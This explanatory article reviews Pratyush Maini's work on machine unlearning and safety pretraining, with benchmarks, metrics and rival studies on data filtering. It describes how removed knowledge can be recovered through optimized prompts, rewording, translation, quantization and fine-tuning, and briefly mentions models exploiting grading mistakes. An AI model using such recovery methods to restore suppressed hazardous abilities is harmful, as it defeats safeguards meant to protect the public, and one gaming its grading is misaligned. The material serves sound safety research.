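# Pratyush Maini on whether machine unlearning can deliver safety and privacy

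## What machine unlearning promises and what Maini has said about it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some chosen part of its data. For a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from trillions of words, the chosen part might be one person's biography, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning they start from the finished model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training.

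Pratyush Maini is a machine-learning researcher who helped build two widely used tools for testing unlearning methods and has come to think that post-hoc fixes alone will not work. His homepage lists him as a PhD candidate at Carnegie Mellon University and a founding member of the company DatologyAI; his most recent unlearning paper, from June 2026, lists only DatologyAI. Much of his research concerns memorization, meaning what a model keeps of individual pieces of training data. He led a 2021 paper on how to tell whether someone trained a model on a given dataset. He also led the 2023 paper *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, which found, according to the summary in his publication list, that individual neurons and layers do not solely determine what a network memorizes. That finding makes it less likely that a memory can be removed by changing one part of the network.

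DatologyAI sells software that selects and generates training data, Faisal (2026) reported in December in *DatologyAI Raises $100 Million at $1 Billion Valuation*. So Maini has a commercial interest in the idea that safety depends on the data used in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. He and his co-authors have released much of the code and data behind the papers, so others can check the results without trusting the company.

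### The retrained model as the standard

A private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article may want a language model to lose what it learned there. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had roughly this case in mind when they designed *TOFU*, a benchmark built on invented authors. The article is the forget set, the data whose effects should go, and the rest of the training data is the retain set, whose effects should stay. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the retrained model. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the original model, once altered, matches the retrained one.

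Theorists state the match as a bound on probabilities. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. In one common form of the definition, an unlearning procedure is good enough if, for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, no test can tell the two apart; larger values permit more of a trace. Checking this directly means training many copies of the model, which nobody can afford to do with a large one. Maini and colleagues therefore settled for comparing the answers of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model.

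Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their data, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the first research on machine unlearning as a response to it. A search engine can honour such a request by removing a link from its index, but a language model has no comparable entry to remove. Copyright owners want something similar for their books and articles, but a newspaper cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of its reporting on the web. Developers may also want to remove hazardous knowledge that they never meant to teach a model.

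Retraining would meet the first two kinds of request by definition, but Maini and colleagues estimate that the data and compute for a large model cost millions of dollars, while a request may concern only one person. They therefore considered only methods whose cost scales with the size of the forget set. Liu adds that the material is hard to find. Before retraining could start, someone would have to locate every reference to Harry Potter, for example, in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

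Liu suggests that providers that already retrain their models regularly could reduce this burden by collecting deletion requests and honouring them in the next round, if the law allows the delay. Another scheme in Liu's survey, called SISA, splits the training data into N parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only the model that used the data, which takes about 1/N of the computation of full retraining, and the procedure itself proves that the data is gone. But large models benefit from learning from all their data together, and SISA loses that benefit. The idea of planning for deletion before training begins predates Maini's version of it.

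### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most practical unlearning methods for large language models take less computation than any of this, but they come without a guarantee. The most common baseline, according to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set.

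The loss has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, and 9.2 at 0.0001. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. It can keep distorting the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and damage unrelated abilities. A common remedy is to mix in ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, weakens its updates as the forget-set text becomes less likely. It treats that text as an answer that people have marked as bad, and compares the text's probability under the current model with its probability under the original one. When the two are equal, NPO's updates are as strong as those of gradient ascent. In the simplest setting, they fall to about 18% of their initial strength once the text is ten times less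 likely than it was under the original model, and to about 2% once it is a hundred times less likely.

Both methods change what the model is likely to write without first locating the knowledge in the weights, and that knowledge may have no clear location. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, attribute this to entanglement, meaning that standard training mixes all sources into one shared set of weights, so any single weight may carry the influence of several. Suppressing one article's facts can then weaken related facts from other articles, or leave part of the article's influence in place.

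### Privacy and safety are different goals

Liu divides the reasons for unlearning into access revocation, where an owner takes data back, and model correction, where developers fix something undesirable in the model. Unlearning for privacy falls under access revocation, since the goal is to leave no trace of particular data. Unlearning for safety is a kind of model correction that aims to remove a dangerous ability, whatever data it came from.

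A model can meet either goal and miss the other. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one chemistry paper that describes a nerve agent. The deletion is perfect for privacy, but the model may still piece the synthesis together from textbooks. Now suppose unlearning leaves another model useless for the synthesis, but that model assigns far lower probabilities to sentences from the paper than a model never trained on it would. The safety goal is met, but an investigator can still infer that the paper was once in the training data. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found this second problem in practice. In *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for comparing unlearning methods, methods that forget too aggressively scored badly on privacy.

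Which goal is harder depends on the adversary. Liu thinks developers can be more lenient about correction, since people already deploy models that they judge "sufficiently safe", whereas revocation may require proof. That seems right for everyday use, but it is less reassuring if someone is trying to recover the dangerous ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) addresses that threat. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, discourages harmful use on common inputs but leaves the underlying capability intact, so adversarial prompts or further training can bring it out.

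The distinction between privacy and safety matters because Maini's evidence and conclusions do not always concern the same goal. TOFU is a privacy benchmark, and Maini and colleagues explicitly set aside "behavior level" unlearning, which tries to make a model forget bad conduct, because they consider alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) a separate field. His best-known later claims, however, are about safety.

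### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model is trained on text saying that Ana Ruiz works at a dairy called Northgate, and is then put through unlearning to remove that fact. When a user asks who employs Ruiz, the model replies that it does not know. But when the user asks it to finish a sentence about her drive to work, it writes "Northgate". This is suppression, in which unlearning stops the model from giving the fact in some answers but leaves it in the weights.

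Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights, so recovering it is as hard as it would be with a retrained model, whether the person probing rewords the question, inspects the network's internal activity or trains it briefly on related facts. The comparison is needed because even a retrained model might guess the dairy correctly if Ruiz lives in a town with one employer, and it would certainly learn the fact if someone taught it again.

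An "I don't know" from a model doesn't show whether it has forgotten a fact or is only failing to produce it. Dorna and colleagues note that language models often fail to produce facts that their parameters still encode, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The problem has persisted. In November 2026, Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, described a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten specific information, but the results changed when the researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts.

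### Maini's statements from 2024 to 2026

Maini was already both doubtful and hopeful about unlearning in TOFU, a January 2024 paper on which he was one of three joint first authors, with Zhili Feng and Avi Schwarzschild. TOFU called existing methods weak, but expected better ones to follow and saw grounds for optimism about people who appear only rarely in the training data. Its closing remarks suggested that alignment can be thought of as a version of unlearning, and that since unlearning mostly fails, perhaps alignment does too. In the paper's words, both kinds of method "do not remove information or behavior from models on the whole". TOFU's experiments, which used invented authors, support the claim about unlearning. For alignment, the paper relied on the analogy and on another group's success in tricking aligned models into giving forbidden answers.

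In April 2025, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) stated that "alignment is *not* unlearning", and that once a model has internalized unsafe information it is "difficult, if not impossible" to unlearn it. Maini again shared first authorship, this time with Sachin Goyal and Dylan Sam. TOFU had called alignment a version of unlearning in 2024, but the two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about what alignment aims to do and the later one was about what it achieves. The 2025 statement summarizes earlier literature, including TOFU. The paper's new experiments test a different approach, which is to change the pretraining data.

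Maini then gave two talks, in which the words are his alone. In *Rethinking LLM Alignment*, a seminar at Stanford on 8 May, Maini (2025) called the usual understanding of safety "frustratingly surface-level" and argued for "natively safe models" in place of "patches of alignment added on top of a harmful model". On 19 July, he spoke at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning under a new title, *What Memorization Research Taught Me About Safety*, with an identical abstract. This account of both talks is based on that abstract, which is milder about unlearning than the April paper. In it, Maini promises to trace methods that "rigorously evaluate attempts at unlearning" but does not say whether the attempts can succeed.

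OpenUnlearning came out in June 2025, between the two talks. Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala of the University of Massachusetts Amherst led the work, and Maini was last author. The abstract calls robust unlearning "crucial" for deploying language models safely, and the conclusion looks forward to robust techniques that the shared framework would help people develop. Within about three months, then, Maini co-authored a paper that described unlearning as perhaps impossible, argued in person for models that would not need patching, and co-authored another paper that treated better unlearning methods as a goal worth organizing a field around. Differences in who was writing surely explain some of this, and a benchmark paper is also an unlikely place to argue that what it measures cannot be done. But the dates do not fit a simple story in which he first believed in post-hoc unlearning and then stopped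 believing in it.

Maini (2026) made his bluntest statement a year later, on 17 June 2026, when he wrote on X that after several years of work on unlearning "it was clear that post-training 'fixes' alone were a dead-end" because "Model learning is way too entangled." This wording comes from a truncated copy on Backlist, a site that ranks posts from its curator's timeline, so any qualification further down is missing. The post also promoted the natively unlearnable models he had just built with Gaurav Ghosal, who led the paper on them, and Aditi Raghunathan. In the 2025 papers, the conclusion sounds less settled than "it was clear" suggests.

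The word "alone" matters because Maini was giving up on repairs that begin only after training has ended. The project he was announcing is itself a way to unlearn, with the means of deletion built into the model beforehand. Some researchers who share his doubts put them more strongly. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post by a researcher on the distillation project, argues that robust post-hoc unlearning may not be achievable, at least not efficiently. It cites a student model that started from random weights and learned to match the outputs of a model without the unwanted skill. The student was slow to relearn that skill, which the post attributes to its never having built the internal structure behind it. On this view, a model must either never learn the skill or be damaged enough to destroy that structure, and even heavy damage does not guarantee that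 the capability is gone.

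## Testing whether knowledge is gone or only hidden

TOFU avoids retraining a large model from scratch by testing unlearning on a small set of invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They then fine-tuned (trained further) two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The models could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning a fresh copy without the chosen authors gives a retrained model that never saw them. This takes so little compute that the team ran every experiment on two GPUs.

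In a trial version of the dataset with 50 fictional authors, GPT-4 placed most births in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "shadows" in book titles. Another language model might produce the same patterns, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and drew title words from a catalogue of real books.

### The truth ratio and forget quality

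Because a wrong answer can mask a fact that the weights still hold, TOFU measures probabilities as well as answers. For a question q, it compares a reworded correct answer ã with five wrong answers â that follow the same template:

truth ratio = [average over the wrong answers of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model was trained on.

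A low truth ratio means that the model stores the fact. For example, Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes historical fiction. If a model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 per token and gives wrong answers such as "romance" 0.15 on average, its truth ratio is 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. A model that doesn't store the fact should have a ratio closer to 1, but not exactly 1, since some wrong answers are less plausible than others.

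Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the retrained one, then compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. A value near zero means that the two models are easy to tell apart, and a value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass. A pass does not prove that the models match, because the test can miss a real difference when there are few questions.

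Maini and colleagues tried four methods on forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors. The first was gradient ascent alone. The second, gradient difference, combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. The third, KL minimization, combines it with a constraint that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The fourth, preference optimization, trains the model to reply that it does not know.

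With two authors to forget, the Llama models stayed useful, but their forget quality never rose above 0.01, and the Phi models stayed below 0.001. These are poor results, because two authors supply only 40 questions and a test on so few is relatively easy to pass. Doubling the length of training did not help. With larger forget sets, some runs reached a high forget quality but ruined the model. One Llama model, asked about an invented author's next project, trailed off into "running running running". In a run with gradient difference, accuracy also fell sharply on the invented authors the model was meant to remember, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. Maini and colleagues read this as a sign of entanglement.

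### How to score well without forgetting

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (December 2025) called TOFU "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. The strongest criticism of TOFU came from Maini's university. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used either TOFU or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They argued that such benchmarks are limited and possibly misleading measures of progress.

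Every TOFU question-and-answer pair contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces any output containing a name from the forget set with a refusal, without changing the model's weights. It refused every forget-set question for the two smaller sets and 99.7% for the largest, and it left all other answers unchanged. They acknowledge that the filter would fail TOFU's own standard, because a retrained model makes up an answer where the filter refuses. But the result shows that a model's failure to answer is, by itself, little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

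Their other test joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retrained model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. Preference optimization, which had done well on single questions, tended to refuse both, and so did a newer method that relies on detecting forbidden questions. Gradient ascent had scored lower on single questions, but its performance changed little on the joined ones. So a benchmark's ranking of methods can depend on whether it asks about one person at a time.

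Most of these flaws make unlearning look better than it is, so the criticism supports Maini's pessimism more than it weakens it. The testing habit behind these flaws also persists. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, points out that weight-editing methods still assume a set of held-out questions is enough to detect leftover knowledge.

### How short a prompt can recover the text

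Maini was third author of a paper that looks for leftover knowledge without relying on ordinary questions. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measure how little input a model needs to reproduce a text. For a text y, they define the Adversarial Compression Ratio as

ACR = |y| ÷ |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y, and both lengths are in tokens. If a 6-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 4. A long prompt could contain the text itself, but a prompt much shorter than the text has no room for it, so the rest must come from the weights. The paper counts any ratio above 1 as memorization.

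An automated search looks for the prompts, which need not make sense to a reader. It never found a short enough prompt for random strings of tokens or for news sentences published after the models were trained. On one mid-sized model, it found short enough prompts for almost half of the famous quotations. A high ratio is good evidence that a text is in the weights, but a low ratio is weak evidence that it is gone, because the search can miss the shortest prompt.

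Schwarzschild and colleagues then trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU's invented authors and used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers word for word, yet a considerable share of those answers still had a ratio above 1. After 20 steps, anyone reading only the replies would have concluded that the model had forgotten Hina Ameen, one of those authors. Asked what her parents did, it named an environmental scientist and an architect, but the right answer was an estate agent and a doctor.

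They also examined a version of Llama-2 from which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. Optimized prompts that contained no information about the answers drew out 57% of the correct responses before unlearning and 50% after it. The model also answered correctly when they asked the questions in Russian. They did not test a model that had never been trained on the books, so some of the 50% may come from guessing. But a drop of only seven points is hard to explain if the knowledge was removed.

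### Recovery by rewording, quantization and retraining

Other groups have found the same pattern by simpler means. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which just paraphrasing the questions raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold.

Quantization is a more telling test, because it gives the model no new information. It rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values to save memory, and companies do it routinely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

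Zhang and colleagues propose that rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning methods take very small steps to avoid damaging the model, which leaves each weight close to where it began. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. Larger steps help the unlearning survive rounding but do more damage, and the group's more selective remedy proved very sensitive to its settings.

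Relearning tests need more care, since training a model on forgotten facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by choosing facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the information had left the weights, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining should have stayed low. But accuracy on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for every method they tried, as long as unlearning left the model's other abilities nearly intact.

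In the corrected version of that experiment, however, the same retraining did not bring back invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warn that tests built on fine-tuned facts may therefore overestimate how robust unlearning is. TOFU is such a test, so its negative results are more convincing, since the early methods failed on what may be the easy case. But a good score on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

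### OpenUnlearning and the reliability of the metrics

In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They trained 60 versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, thirty of them on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, written as the original question-and-answer pairs, as paraphrases or as biographies. The training data for the other thirty left those facts out, though some of it was similar, such as wrong answers to the same questions or the lives of real celebrities.

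A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

They measured robustness on about 400 further models, produced by eight unlearning methods. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that still had the knowledge according to the metric. Then they briefly trained the remaining models and a retrained model on the forget set. The relearning score is the retrained model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1. If the metric rises by 0.2 in the retrained model and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, the score is 0.5, because the unlearned model still had knowledge that the metric had missed. A separate quantization score falls when a metric rises sharply after 4-bit rounding.

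The results for six of the 12 metrics were as follows.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
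| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Extraction Strength, which ranked first, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The table ranks the metric using two harmonic means, which are averages that stay low when either number is low. The first gives its robustness, 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 ÷ (0.95 + 0.68) = 0.79. The second combines robustness with faithfulness, giving 2 × 0.92 × 0.79 ÷ (0.92 + 0.79) = 0.85.

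The truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12 metrics, but its relearning score was only 0.43. (OpenUnlearning redefines the ratio so that a high value indicates knowledge of the fact, the reverse of TOFU.) It is good at distinguishing a model that never learned a fact from one that readily outputs it, but much worse at detecting knowledge that is still in the model but hidden, which is the case that matters for unlearning. Even Extraction Strength missed some hidden knowledge, and in their conference slides Dorna and colleagues concluded that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". They did not test the Adversarial Compression Ratio.

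The ranking also does not carry over to other kinds of model. Chen, He and colleagues ran a similar audit in *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026) on a model that handles images as well as text. BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, came first with 0.950 overall. The truth ratio came third. Its relearning score rose from 0.43 to 0.992, but its faithfulness dropped to 0.81. The most faithful metric, at 0.991, was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a retrained model, which TOFU had used from the start. Extraction Strength was not among the 13 metrics tested, so the study does not show whether it would still rank first. But a developer who picks a metric because it did well on TOFU has little assurance that it will work elsewhere.

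### Which methods come out ahead

Dorna and colleagues also ranked the eight unlearning methods on TOFU, giving each 27 attempts to find good settings. They combined scores for forgetting, utility and privacy. The forgetting score is high when the better metrics detect little of the knowledge. The utility score covers the model's other abilities and its fluency. The privacy score uses membership inference, which tries to work out whether a text was in the training data, and is high when the results are close to those on the retrained model.

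| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | about 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization that drops the comparison with the original model, came first. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-set text, was close behind. A third method reached 0.42, and the other five scored 0.15 or less.

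On the overall score, SimNPO gets about nine-tenths of the way to the retrained model. That is in tension with the pessimism about unlearning in *Safety Pretraining*, which Maini and his co-authors had published two months earlier. SimNPO does less well on privacy, scoring 0.63 against the retrained model's 1.00, so it still leaves a statistical trace of the deleted authors. The ranking also leaves out the relearning test, so SimNPO's score shows that the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one in several respects, but not how easily the facts would come back. These were also fine-tuned facts in a very small model, a setting where Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that unlearning is easiest.

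The order depends heavily on the scoring. Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last place to first and SimNPO falls to sixth. That version is hard to defend because its formula gives the retrained model about 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods that are supposed to imitate it (last column). It rewards forgetting beyond the level of a model that never saw the data. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a plain average of forgetting, utility and robustness. Their model scored 0.622 before any unlearning, the retrained model 0.638 and the two best methods 0.647, so less than 0.02 separated doing nothing from the ideal.

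These failures do not prove that removal is impossible. Deeb and Roger argue for continuing to pursue it, because no trick for getting past a model's refusals can recover knowledge that is no longer in the weights. They propose judging a method by the highest accuracy any attacker can recover on the held-out facts, given the weights and the rest of the facts. This test works only for facts that nobody could guess from related ones, so it does not cover general skills. Within that limit, it is much harder to game than a list of questions. For example, a name filter would not help, because the attacker has the weights and can run the model without the filter.

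## Maini's case for building safety in during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a safe model must start in pretraining, by controlling what the model learns from. They reason that language models learn harmful patterns during pretraining because raw web text contains them. Alignment training comes later and only redirects or suppresses what the model has learned, and they describe unlearning as "difficult, if not impossible".

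Maini and colleagues' Outer Onion Hypothesis compares a model's risks to the layers of an onion. It holds that alignment training can remove risks near the surface of the model's behaviour but hardly reaches those at the core, which the model absorbed early in pretraining. They also draw a comparison with children, who first learn about violence and injustice in settings where adults can explain them. The hypothesis is loose because they never define how deep a risk lies or how to measure it. But it suggests that two models can look equally safe after alignment and then differ sharply after further training, and the paper's main experiment tests for such a difference.

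### Rewriting the web for a small model

Maini and colleagues trained several 1.7-billion-parameter language models on different versions of the same web-based data. They first scored the text for safety on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. They ran two classifiers on each text and used the higher score, which catches more harmful material but also flags more harmless text. Automatic scorers can make serious mistakes. One language model the team tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

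The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive. For example, the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and gives reasons. The team then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. The rewritten text alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

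Finally, the team inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at about 5% of the positions in unsafe text, chosen at random. A model trained on this text learns to predict the tag near harmful material, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions as the model generates text. At each step, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag and keeps the most probable of the rest.

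After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Each model then complied with almost none of the harmful requests in four standard tests. Differences between the models appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
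| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with tags only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

Much of the drop from 20% to 8% probably comes from SafeBeam, which is applied when the model generates text and isn't built into its weights. A company that serves the model to customers can enforce SafeBeam, but anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without it.

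The changes to the data had little effect on general ability. The average score over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. This fits the claim of "no performance degradation on general tasks" that Maini and colleagues make in the abstract of the conference version.

The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no apparent loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. A follow-up led by Dylan Sam, with Maini as third author, suggests how both could be true. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the safety data earlier slightly reduced over-refusal when the model generated text in the ordinary way, but slightly increased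 it with SafeBeam.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that safety training in pretraining can outlast safety training added later, at least through a round of further training on school mathematics. It does not test the premise about unlearning, because Maini and colleagues compared kinds of safety training and ran no unlearning method. For that premise they cite TOFU and the study of adversarial compression, both of which Maini co-wrote, as well as *LIMA*, which is about alignment, and the paper that introduced the WMDP questions and the unlearning method RMU. The experiments in which other groups recovered unlearned facts support the premise better than these citations do.

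The effect of starting early is also hard to separate from the effect of using more data. The models' pretraining included billions of tokens of safety material, while conventional safety training uses far less. The comparison of tags in pretraining (8%) with tags in fine-tuning (30%) has the same weakness. Much more safety data after pretraining might have narrowed the gap.

A more basic problem is that the argument is about capabilities, but the experiment measures behaviour. Maini and colleagues write that post-hoc methods fail to remove "harmful capabilities", and Sachin Goyal used the same term in an April 2025 talk on their work. But the attack success rate only measures how often a model complies with a request. A model may refuse even when it is able to answer, or comply and produce nonsense.

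*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) groups safety pretraining with human-feedback training and safety fine-tuning, as methods that teach a model when to use a capability without removing it. This classification seems right, because Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text specifically to keep the information in it, and inserted their tags into text that the classifiers had marked as unsafe. "Alignment is *not* unlearning" is true, but the same applies to safety pretraining, which is closer to suppression that is harder to undo with later training.

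Some readers drew much larger conclusions. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a LessWrong post, proposes that safety pretraining has basically solved inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue only the goals its developers intended. Its main reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploiting any mistake in the grading, whereas pretraining only teaches it to imitate its data. That is a real difference, but the experiment counted how often a small model complied with harmful requests, which cannot show what goals, if any, the model was pursuing.

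### Why filtering failed here and worked elsewhere

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on raw data, which is the most surprising result in the table. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never trained on harmful text does not learn how to respond to it, and they conclude that safety "is not about censorship."

In *Deep Ignorance*, published four months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported success with what looks very much like censorship. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strict version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two listed keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last phase of training.

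The team tested the models on WMDP's four-option biology questions. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%, while random guessing would average 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

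O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and no defence the team tried survived an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

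Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, whereas earlier work had removed whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

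They also ran RMU on an unfiltered model, a comparison missing from *Safety Pretraining*. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to restore full medical ability in the token-filtered model as in the RMU model. The document-filtered model required only 1.5 times as many, so a developer who filters crudely may gain little over unlearning. Both ratios grew with model size.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these results differ from Maini's because the targets differ. A model can write an insult or go along with a harmful request using only its general command of language, so removing toxic text leaves that ability in place and may keep the model from learning to recognize toxicity. A protocol for modifying a virus, by contrast, depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily make up for their absence.

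O'Brien and colleagues checked this idea on two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. Both models are small, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of large ones, but the result fits their explanation.

Rathi and Radford give another reason to think that filtering out knowledge need not make refusals harder to teach. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. This may be easy to teach because the model has barely trained on medical terms, whereas toxic text combines common words in a hostile way. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost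 as often as medical ones.

If this account is right, Maini's objection to censorship holds for conduct but not for specialized facts. But models can sometimes infer facts that were removed from their training data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data about an artificial world where certain drugs cause certain outcomes. They kept statements of the form "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient might need, and removed those that start from the harm and name a drug that causes it. After benign fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded 43% of the time, because the models had learned to reverse the remaining statements. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought the rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

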